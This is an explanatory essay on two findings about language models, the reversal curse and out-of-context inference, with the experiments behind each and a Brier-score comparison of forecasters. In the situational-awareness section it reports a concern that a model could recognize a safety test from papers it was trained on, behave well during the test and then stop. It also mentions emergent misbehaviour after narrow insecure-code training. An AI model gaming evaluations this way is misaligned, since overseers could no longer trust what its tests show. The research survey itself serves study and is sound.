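# The reversal curse and out-of-context inference: did any theory predict both?

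## How models learn from text, and what counts as a forecast

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It gets most of its knowledge from practice at predicting text that people wrote. Generalization is how it performs on questions and situations that its training text never contained. Two findings about generalization from 2023 to 2025 are hard to reconcile. A model that has learned "A is B" in training usually cannot produce A when prompted with B, a failure called the reversal curse. Yet models can state facts that no single training example contains, if many examples jointly imply them, and can describe tendencies they acquired in training that no training text mentioned.

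Each finding is easy to explain alone. The reversal curse is unsurprising if models only store strings of words, and their ability to work out unstated facts is unsurprising if they understand what they read. But a child who hears who Tom Cruise's mother is can say who her son is, and would have far more trouble piecing together a fact from clues scattered over hundreds of documents. Models fail at the first task, which looks easy, and succeed at the second, which looks hard. Many explanations have been proposed since, but it is much less clear whether anyone holding one of them could have predicted both results in advance, or did.

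This matters because nobody can test a model on every input it will meet. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, note that standard training shapes behaviour fairly reliably on inputs like the training examples, but that models in use will meet other kinds of input. So anyone who infers from a model's training data what the model wants ("it saw thousands of helpful answers, so it wants to help") relies on a forecast of generalization, usually an unwritten one. Hunter and colleagues say that the field has "repeatedly been surprised", both by models' failures to draw conclusions that the training text supported and by the broad effects of narrow training, as when models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated topics. A developer who deletes dangerous material from the training text also relies on a forecast,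 because a model might infer the missing material from the science that remains, as Evans (2023) pointed out in the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*.

### Learning by predicting the next token

The models discussed here are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token, a word or a fragment of one, from the tokens before it. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how they are trained. A developer starts with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. The network takes in a stretch of text and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next tokens and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the error. It then performs a gradient update, using calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss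 on the current examples, and moving the weight slightly in that direction. This makes the true text slightly more probable, and the program goes on to the next batch.

To explain the loss, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The penalty for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs about 0.69, and 0.01 costs about 4.6, so the penalty is heaviest where the model had nearly ruled out the word that came. The loss is the average penalty over all T tokens of the text:

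loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before t)

Greene explains that with base-2 logarithms, the same quantity is the average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the methods of modern AI as mostly ways to use such a predictor.

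The formula runs in one direction, from earlier text to later text. On the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", a model is trained to predict Pfeiffer's name from text that includes Cruise's, but not the reverse. This asymmetry may help cause the reversal curse, but it can't fully explain it, because models can sometimes state facts that their training text never states, even though they aren't directly trained to do that either.

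Developers call this long first stage pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits that stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

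Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Experimenters use it because they can write the dataset themselves, so they know exactly which facts the model is trained on at this stage, in which words and in which order. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o on made-up facts. No existing text combined these facts, so a model that combined them correctly could not be repeating an answer from its training data.

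### A fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights

A model can draw on a fact from its prompt or from its training. A fact is in-context if it appears in the prompt, which is the text the model receives when it answers. Reading the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a new prompt starts without the fact. If the fact appeared in the training text instead, gradient updates left some trace of it in the weights, and the prompt contains only the question.

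In a 2023 talk, Evans illustrated the difference with two premises, "A implies B" and "A". When both are in the prompt, a model such as GPT-4 can easily tell that B is true. In the other case, each premise is a separate training document, and the model is trained until it can reproduce both. It is then asked whether B is true, with nothing else in the prompt and no room to write out its reasoning. Before showing results, Evans asked the audience to guess whether models could do this, and said the question was still partly open.

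The gap between the two conditions can be wide. When the sentence about Cruise's mother is in the prompt, models can name her son, but they cannot when they have seen it only in training. Since they can make the inference, the problem must be in how training stores the fact or how the model retrieves it. Evans also cited an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which GPT-4 had to say which of two famous people, whose birth years it knew, was born first. It was right 71% of the time when the births fell between 1900 and 1950, and barely beat chance when they fell within a span of ten years.

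The usual term for the successes is out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model is working from. The primer's example is a question that asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model reasoning in context writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the 1989 prize, then gives Cela as the answer. A model reasoning out of context answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing any intermediate steps, presumably by combining two facts that it learned separately.

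Evans notes that other definitions of out-of-context inference exist. The primer's definition is broad enough to include arithmetic done without written steps, where all the numbers are in the prompt. The narrower sense relevant to the two findings requires that the model saw the premises only in training and reaches the conclusion without writing any steps.

Where the reasoning happens is partly conjecture. For the Nobel question, Evans assumes the model reasons in the forward pass, the single computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The alternative, described in the 2023 talk, is that training has already combined the premises and the model only retrieves the result. It is also not always certain that the model reasoned at all, because its training text may have stated the answer. Evans thinks this is unlikely for Swift and Cela.

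Results on questions of this type are mixed. Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they had already learned. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) tested newer models on real facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that chain two facts and 34% of those that chain three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse.

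The Nobel question calls for deduction. Out-of-context reasoning can also be inductive, where the model infers a latent fact, which many examples jointly imply but none states. For example, if a thousand separate documents each give a shop's takings for one date, and none of the dates is a Tuesday, the latent fact is that the shop closes on Tuesdays. Evans allows that some of this inductive reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a shorter way to encode the data. The latent fact can also be a tendency of the model itself. A model trained to choose risky options, on data that never mention risk, may later describe itself as "risk-loving". This is a behavioural self-description, a correct report of a tendency that the training data instilled but never described.

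### Forecasts and retrodictions

A forecast is a statement of what an experiment will show, recorded before anyone knows the result. A retrodiction is an explanation, given after the result is known, that would have implied it. Philosophers of science, whose closest term for retrodiction is "accommodation", have argued for nearly two centuries about how much the difference matters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the main positions. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill thought it strange that scientists should be impressed by such coincidences. John Maynard Keynes later took Mill's side with a better argument. He held that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to it, but that people who propose one in advance usually have some independent reason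 to believe it, and that reason deserves the credit.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then lists the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred outcomes before the first toss, and the first 99 prove correct. Both have stated the same theory, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. Colin Howson's counterexample shows that data can still support a theory that was fitted to them. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times and uses the draws to estimate the share of black tickets. The draws support that estimate well, even though it was derived from them.

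Howson's case works because the urn leaves only one number to estimate. Views about language models are much less precise. One such view is that models learn the statistical patterns of text. If reversal had worked, a defender could have said that people often restate a fact in the other order and that models picked up the habit. Since it failed, the defender can say that the pattern ran in one direction. A view that can explain either result gets very little support from retrodicting the one that occurred. Karl Popper similarly complained that Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis could be stretched to explain any outcome.

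A view published before an experiment may imply the result without anyone drawing the implication at the time. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, regardless of which came first. Such a view deserves more credit than an explanation devised to fit the result, but less than a forecast, because whoever draws the implication later already knows what to look for.

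Besides predating the results, a theory must pass a two-sided test: it must imply both which generalizations fail and which succeed. In 2022, someone sceptical of language models across the board could have predicted that reversal would fail, but the same scepticism would have led them to predict, wrongly, that models couldn't infer latent facts. A general enthusiast could have been right about latent facts but would have expected reversal to work.

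### Scoring a forecaster on both questions

A scoring rule from weather forecasting puts numbers on this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions the modern version is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

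Here N is the number of questions, f is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Brier's own scale counts the error on "rain" and on "no rain" separately, and so runs to 2.)

Four imaginary forecasters each answer two questions, whether reversal will work and whether models will infer latent facts. Reversal did not work, so o = 0 for the first question, and models did infer latent facts, so o = 1 for the second.

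| Forecaster | Reversal: stated probability and squared error | Latent facts: stated probability and squared error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.1, error 0.01 | 0.1, error 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Optimist | 0.9, error 0.81 | 0.9, error 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5, error 0.25 | 0.5, error 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discriminating forecaster | 0.1, error 0.01 | 0.9, error 0.01 | 0.01 |

The pessimist and the optimist get the same score, and both do worse than a forecaster who answers 0.5 to both questions. Their exact probabilities do not matter much. A forecaster who gives the same probability p to both questions scores (p² + (1 − p)²)/2, which equals 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². This score is lowest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it rises as p moves away from 0.5. So a forecaster who applies a general view that models generalize well, or that they generalize badly, to both questions scores worse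 than one who guesses, and the gap grows with the forecaster's confidence in that view.

Brier had proved more generally that a forecaster who always gives the same probability scores best by giving the frequency with which the event occurs, and can improve on that score only by distinguishing one occasion from another. In Brier's sample of ten forecasts, rain fell three times. A forecast of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better, while the actual, varied forecasts scored 0.19.

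The example is somewhat unfair to the generalists, because it pairs one failure with one success, and somebody chose that pair after seeing the answers. The score of a blanket view depends on the mix of questions. If nine of ten experiments succeeded, an optimist who always said 0.9 would score 0.09 and easily beat the coin-flipper.

Two questions are also very few. Among people who toss a coin to give each a definite yes or no, one in four will get both right and score a perfect 0. Maher's second person, who was convincing after 99 tosses, would not have been after two. With so short a record, a forecaster's reasons matter more than the score, because other people can apply them to experiments that nobody has run yet.

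## What the reversal experiments found

A group that included Evans named the reversal curse in September 2023. Two members had noticed the effect while studying out-of-context reasoning, and the group then designed experiments to isolate it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reports three experiments, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-1. These models are now several generations old.

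### Invented celebrities

For the first experiment, GPT-4 made up names and descriptions of celebrities, and the researchers paired them at random. Daphne Barrington became the director of a virtual-reality film, *A Journey Through Time*, and Uriah Hawthorne became the composer of an underwater symphony, *Abyssal Melodies*. In the training set, 30 of these facts always had the name first, and 30 others always had the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order, because earlier work by the group had found that paraphrases help models generalize.

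The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then tested it with prompts worded differently from anything in the training set. For facts trained with the description first, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description. For facts trained with the name first, it produced the right description 50.0% of the time when given the name. The second score is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. When the prompts reversed the trained order, the scores were 0.1% for description-first facts and 0.0% for name-first facts.

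The model could score zero and still have learned something, because accuracy depends only on the answer it gives. Suppose training had made Barrington's name a hundred times more probable as the answer to a question about the film's director, raising it from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The model would still give another answer, and accuracy would stay at zero. So for each name-first fact, the group also gave the model ten prompts containing the description and averaged the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct name. They did the same for a wrong name picked at random from the training set. They needed this control because fine-tuning may make all the invented names more probable. Only a learned link from the description to its own name would make the correct name more probable than the others.

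The researchers found no such link. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the wrong one, or roughly 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. Across three runs at each of four model sizes, the wrong name was slightly more likely in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but none of the differences were statistically significant. With 30 facts per comparison, the tests could have missed a very small effect, but not one close to the size of the effect in the trained order.

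A later dispute shows why the control matters. A blog post reported overcoming the reversal curse by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on a made-up fact about Tom Cruise. Berglund, Tong and colleagues replied, in a discussion of their paper on the web forum LessWrong, that training on a single name may just make a model say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question.

### Attempts to rescue the generalization

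Failing to find an effect doesn't prove that it never occurs, and the group acknowledged that some untried setup might work. They tried quite a few:

- They varied the settings of the training program, with 20 combinations on the smallest GPT-3 and a further search on a Llama-1 model. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero.
- They added thirty more celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents. A model could have learned from these that facts of this type tend to turn up both ways round, and applied the pattern to the others.
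- They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts in each group and 100 wordings of each fact. The smallest GPT-3 then scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse.
- They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains only a set of numbers placed in front of the prompt. A Llama-1 model trained this way predicted the name no better from the right description than from an unrelated one.

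When the prompt gave three worked examples and then the fact, three of the four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions. The smallest scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other.

### Instructions and real parents

Another experiment trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering 1,100 questions, rather than on facts. In one version the question came first, as in "Answer 'What was your favorite book as a child?' with 'Charlotte's Web'". In the other the answer came first, so the instruction was to answer with "Charlotte's Web" on seeing that question. For 1,000 of the questions, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, so that the models could learn what the instructions were for. The remaining 100 were used for testing. Models trained on question-first instructions answered more than 80% of these correctly, while models trained on answer-first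 instructions answered less than 7% correctly. Those few successes were probably luck, since a model that reuses another answer from its training will occasionally give a suitable one.

The best-known numbers come from the experiment on real people. The group took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. The group then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. It succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though it needed just one correct answer in ten tries.

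The gap is larger than the difference between 79% and 33%, because the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. On those pairs, the forward score is 100% by construction. But choosing pairs by their forward success biases the comparison against the reverse direction. The researchers also didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, so they couldn't tell how many of the correctly reversed facts had appeared there in both orders. They called their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

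### Models trained from scratch

The models learned about the invented celebrities through fine-tuning, and facts learned in pretraining might behave differently. Max H, a LessWrong commenter, predicted that order would matter less, and perhaps not at all, if the facts were in a strong model's pretraining data.

A second team, already working on nearly the same question, published its results a few days after the first paper. In *Physics of Language Models*, the source of the birth-year comparisons that Evans cited, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and the name always came first. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.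 When the training set held five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled, the models answered forward questions about these details correctly more than 96% of the time on average.

Allen-Zhu and Li then asked the models for a person's name, given the biographical details. They trained the models on these reverse questions and answers for half of the people and tested them on the other half, so the models had ample chance to learn the task. The easiest version supplied all six details and asked only for the first name, of which there were 400. Accuracy was still close to zero, and it stayed there when every sentence of the biography began with the full name, and when they used larger models and 5 million people. It rose only when they rewrote the biographies to put some of the details before the name, so that the question no longer reversed the order of the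 training text. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), a paper on remedies, similarly found that reversal worked only if training had also made the model predict the entity that comes first.

These models were far smaller than GPT-3, so the experiment doesn't quite test Max H's prediction about strong models. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a strong model, GPT-4, on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. The novel must have been in its pretraining data, probably many times. Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which pretraining documents affect a model's answers, also found that order mattered.

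GPT-4 did much better with the Bible, where it could often find the preceding verse. It wrote down the number of the given verse, subtracted one, and recited the verse with the new number. Bible texts sometimes print the number before the verse and sometimes after it, so the training text contains both orders this method needs, from verse to number and from number to verse.

### Objections to the reading of the result

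Several people objected that "A is B" often doesn't imply "B is A". As the LessWrong commenter Dweomite pointed out, "Ben is swimming" does not mean that swimming is Ben. This is a fair criticism of the shorthand, which *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns can mislead. The paper instead defines reversal by inverse relations. If training presents a fact in which A has some relation to B, the test is whether the model can get from B back to A by the inverse relation. For example, "is the mother of" pairs with "is a child of".

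It is weaker as an objection to the experiments. The researchers intended each description of an invented celebrity to fit only one person. Evans replied in the discussion that even a model unsure whether a sentence could be reversed should have given the right name slightly more probability than a random one, but the models gave it no more. The instruction experiment doesn't depend on "is". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study that separated word order from the meaning of inverse relations, traced the failure to word order rather than to a misunderstanding of the inverse.

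Another objection is that the parents are obscure. Far more people have heard of Tom Cruise than of his mother, and a fact about her may be remembered mainly as a fact about him. A commenter, jefftk, predicted that humans would show the same gap. Another, Caspar Oesterheld, predicted the opposite, because people can recognize many names that they couldn't recall. Neither had data. The objection weakens the celebrity experiment, and Cruise is a particularly poor example. His mother goes by more than one name, and Berglund and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could sometimes name her son with a different prompt. One of them later agreed that they should have picked someone else. But obscurity can't explain the results for the invented celebrities, since nobody had heard of any of them.

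People also have some trouble with reversed order. Most of us are slower at saying the alphabet backwards, and psychologists have found that memorized lists are harder to recall backward than forward. Berglund and colleagues accept the parallel but know of no human effect as stark as theirs, in which models showed no learning in the reverse direction.

GPT-4 might also have known the answers and withheld them. OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and a celebrity's mother could easily count as one. To check this, the group tested the Llama-1 models, which had not been trained this way, on the parent questions. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child.

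The Llama-1 check doesn't address a subtler version of this worry. A language model learns to predict what people write, which isn't always true. If a thousand documents say that Barrington directed the film and none starts with the film and ends with her name, a model that imitates them well might learn that people don't write the fact in that order. Berglund and colleagues concede that a model could have inferred the reversed fact without showing it in its answers. Measuring probabilities doesn't help much, because those too are probabilities of what someone would write. A better test would make either answer natural.

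### When the answers are listed

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, ran a test of this kind. They fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities, leaving out the facts that appeared in both orders. They then asked each question in two forms, one open-ended and one multiple-choice with four options, where guessing would score about 25%. The results for Meta's Llama 2 13B are typical. The open-ended scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's reply, on a scale of 0 to 100.

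| Order in training | Question | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 95.6 | 66.8% |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 2.2 | 70.3% |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 91.0 | 27.8% |
| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 5.7 | 25.5% |

The free answers reproduce the reversal curse, but the curse seems to vanish for name-first facts when the options are listed. A model that almost never produced Barrington's name in its free answers picked it from four options about 70% of the time. Training on name-first sentences had evidently left something in the weights that connects her to the film, which the free question did not bring out.

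The results for facts stated with the description first are stranger. The model usually answered "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked an open-ended question about who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but it did little better than chance when asked to choose him from four options.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The fact began with a name at least 70% of the time, and usually over 90%. This tendency explains both halves of the table. After name-first training, a model can start from "Daphne Barrington", recall her description, and match it to the question. After description-first training, starting from a name requires recalling the fact backwards, which the model can't do. In one case, Llama 2 13B wrote that Xavier Pendleton, a wrong option, had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and then chose him.

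The tendency also persisted after further training. Lin and colleagues extended training on description-first facts from 3 to 20 passes through the data, and in a separate attempt added multiple-choice questions and answers about other invented people. Scores on the original facts stayed close to chance. Two models with 70 billion weights showed the same general pattern.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the curse is mainly a failure of backward recall, and that success on the name-first questions refutes the claim that models can't grasp that A and B are the same. The first conclusion fits their data well, but the second seems too strong, because a model could pass those questions using forward recall alone. It would only have to recall what it had learned about each listed name and compare that with the description in the prompt, and models handle comparisons within a prompt easily. The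 results also count against the idea that models know the reversed facts but avoid writing them. If that were so, listing the options should have helped with description-first facts too.

Larger and newer models show a similar split between recalling and recognizing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from their ordinary training. Without answer options, 12 of them did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct form and 74% in reverse. With options, no model did worse on reverse questions, and nine did better. The paper concludes that the models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But web text states many facts in both directions, so some of these models may have learned each direction separately. Picking the right option may also, again, need only forward recall.

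A forecast about reversal therefore has to specify the test. Early in 2023, someone might have predicted that a model trained only on name-first sentences could not identify a person from a description. That prediction would have been correct for tests where the model had to produce the name, but not for those where it chose from four names.

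## What models inferred without being told

Shortly before it named the reversal curse, the same group published a more encouraging result. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model trained on a description of a test could pass the test without having seen an example. They were thinking of safety tests, because pretraining text includes research papers that explain how developers test models. A model that connected a test prompt with such a paper could behave well during the test and then stop.

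### Acting on a description

The team invented seven chatbots, each with one task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The training documents described these chatbots but included no examples of their answers. The test prompt named a chatbot and included a question but gave no hint of the chatbot's task, so the model had to rely on the description from training.

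At first this failed. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description, and it scored at most 6% on 100 questions per chatbot. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task.

Next, ChatGPT rewrote each description in 300 different ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and accuracy rose to 17%. The team also tried adding worked examples from three chatbots that were not in the test, from which a model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. These examples did not help without paraphrases. With the examples included, replacing a tenth of the identical copies with paraphrases was enough to raise the model's accuracy above its level before training. The team did not claim to know why paraphrases help. One guess, in the discussion of the group's post introducing the work,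 *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, was that a few good paraphrases account for most of the gain. Paraphrases did not help with reversal, where reverse accuracy stayed at zero even with 100 wordings of each fact.

With both paraphrases and worked examples, larger models did better. On one of the prompts, average accuracy rose from 10% for the smallest of four GPT-3 models to 37% for the largest. The average hides a lot:

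| Chatbot's task | Smallest GPT-3 | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed phrase | 60% | 100% |
| Give the antonym | 0% | 70% |
| Give the calling code | 0% | 60% |
| Judge the sentiment | 10% | 10% |
| Extract a name | 0% | 10% |
| Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first three tasks. On this prompt, the largest model never answered in German, as Pangolin, the paper's main example, is supposed to. The largest model's average ranged from 5% to 42% across seven prompts, depending on the wording. With one prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, even in a harder version that mentioned only the company behind the chatbot. Some of the trend also reflects ordinary ability, because the smaller models were worse at these tasks even when the prompt contained the description. They could recall the descriptions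 well enough, but were much worse at acting on them.

Some of the successes may also have depended on written steps. Given "Australia", a model might write "The calling code is +61", which restates the task before giving the number. When a researcher reran the test and accepted only bare answers such as "+61", accuracy fell from 34% to 17%. It recovered almost completely when the prompt included examples of bare answers, so the models could probably do the task without the extra words all along.

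Berglund and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether models could do more than follow a description. In one, the training text included conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news sources. For 40 of the chatbots, it also showed which source was right. When one source was right about three-quarters of those 40, GPT-3 followed that source on the other 20 chatbots 92% of the time, although no training document contained a statement that either source was more reliable.

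In the other experiment, the team used reinforcement learning on a Llama-1 model. They gave up to one point for a positive film review and ten more for writing it in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model previously trained on Pangolin's description wrote 88% of its reviews in German after 500 updates. A second model, trained without that description, never learned to earn the bonus. Its reward levelled off at about 0.95, while the first model's reached 9.16.

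### A city known only by its distances

In the chatbot experiment, at least one document stated that Pangolin answers in German. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) removed this kind of statement and left only its consequences.

The researchers gave five famous cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about each one's distance and direction from known cities. For example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney and 11,800 km from Santiago. Each distance places the city somewhere on a circle around the known city. Two such circles cross in at most two places, and a third distance is enough to tell which one is right. Paris can therefore be found by combining statements, but not from any single one. To prevent shortcuts, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, shifted each distance at random by up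 to 200 km, and gave about half the distances in miles.

Ten copies of GPT-3.5 were each trained on about 5,000 statements per city and then asked what the code names stood for. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked to pick a common food in City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

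A model might say "Paris" simply because Paris is famous. To rule this out for questions without answer options, the researchers measured how often the same model said "Paris" when asked about the other code names. This baseline serves the same purpose as the random names in the reversal experiments, and the models scored clearly above it.

Two features of the design made the task easier than it sounds. Every prompt began with a note that a GPS company encodes real cities by number and that the model can look up their names. The models were therefore told that City 50337 was a real city, though not which one. The choice of famous cities also helped. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to other places in Turkey. It also had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French town, though not from London.

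The result is surprising because nobody trained the models to say what City 50337 is. If two models predicted its distances equally well but only one could also name it as "Paris", their training loss would be identical, so no gradient update would reward the ability to name it. Models weren't directly trained to state the reversed celebrity facts either, so the lack of direct training can't explain why models could name the city but couldn't reverse the facts.

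### Functions

A second task used 19 simple functions on whole numbers, each with a meaningless six-letter name. One training example applies a function called kwoats to −75 and gives the output −19. That pair fits "divide by 4 and round down", "add 56" and countless other functions, so identifying the right one requires combining many pairs. GPT-3.5 was trained on 96,000 examples across all the functions.

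The fine-tuned models could write correct definitions for most of the simplest functions. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2, and some of their failures are hard to explain. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but x + 5 essentially never, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues list several possible reasons, including noise and the way the model splits text into tokens, but don't choose between them. Familiarity from pretraining doesn't seem to fully explain the successes, because the models also did well on functions such as x + 883, which few web pages are likely to have mentioned.

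The team also tested whether models could combine functions, either by adding or subtracting their outputs or by feeding one function into another. This was the only test whose question type also appeared in training. The team trained the models on combinations of eight of the functions and tested them on combinations of the rest. Scores beat the baselines by 20% for adding and subtracting and by 6% for feeding one function into another.

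Models passed two further tests that look like reversals but didn't require them to produce a name from what it stands for. In the first, they were given a function's name and an output and could find the input, although training had always run from input to output. Because the name is in the prompt, a model can recall the function and then invert it, which it already knew how to do from pretraining. In the second, they could pick out the name that belonged to a given definition from five listed in the prompt. Lin and colleagues found that listing the options lets a model answer using forward recall.

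Treutlein later checked whether a model that can define a function uses the definition to compute its outputs. For each pairing of a model with a function, Treutlein compared accuracy on inputs outside the trained range with the accuracy of the definitions that the model wrote. The correlation was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. One model trained on 1.75x got 82% of the new inputs right, yet its definitions included 1.5x, 2x and 3.5x, which matched its outputs much worse than the true function did. Scores for single functions are noisy, which would lower the correlation somewhat. Even so, a model can learn to compute a function well without being able to say what it is, and its definitions don't seem to come from whatever produces its outputs.

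### Mixtures, coins and parity

A name like kwoats might help the model by giving it something to attach the latent fact to. The researchers therefore designed a task without names, using two functions chosen from five. Each training example gave three inputs and their outputs from one of the two functions, with no indication of which one it was or that there were two. The models learned to predict these outputs almost perfectly. They were poor at picking the right two functions from a list, but did better than the baseline. They also did better than untrained models at identifying how many functions there were.

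Another task tested how much evidence a model can add up. Each document reported one flip of one of four named coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails, and the bias was 70% for half the models and 80% for the rest. To see how many flips it takes to tell these apart, suppose there are n of them. A 70% coin lands heads 0.7n times on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.46√n, and an 80% coin lands heads 0.8n times, with a standard deviation of 0.40√n. To be wrong only 10% of the time, the cutoff between them must lie 1.28 standard deviations from each average:

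0.1n = 1.28 × (0.46 + 0.40) × √n

This gives n ≈ 121, and the exact calculation by Treutlein and colleagues gives 122. No document contained more than one.

When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, which was wrong for half of them. But models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and from the strength of the preference the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The weights did encode the difference between the coins, even though the models' answers barely showed it. The models had also learned an exaggerated bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 could identify the direction of a coin's bias but could not tell biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 could do both.

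The last task was a logic puzzle. Eight variables with meaningless names each had the value 0 or 1, and each training example showed whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even. If A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + E is even, then D and E must differ, but neither example gives the value of any single variable. When asked directly for the values, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct ones an average probability of 80%.

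### The same examples in the prompt

The researchers also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned and asked it the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks. It beat the baselines on the two function tasks, but not on cities, coins or parity.

The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting isn't quite fair, since fine-tuning used thousands of examples. But GPT-3.5 scored about the same with 10 examples in the prompt as with 200, so more examples might not have helped. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did better than GPT-3.5 with the city examples in its prompt but still did worse than fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues picked tasks they expected to suit fine-tuning and made no effort to improve the prompts. They warn against concluding that fine-tuning works better in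 general.

Still, the hidden-city result is the opposite of the reversal result. Most GPT-3 models could reverse a fact about an invented celebrity every time when it was in the prompt, but never after being trained on it. Models identified the hidden cities after training on the evidence, but failed when the evidence was in the prompt. Anyone who expected models to always reason better, or always worse, about information in the prompt than about information from training would have been wrong about one of these results.

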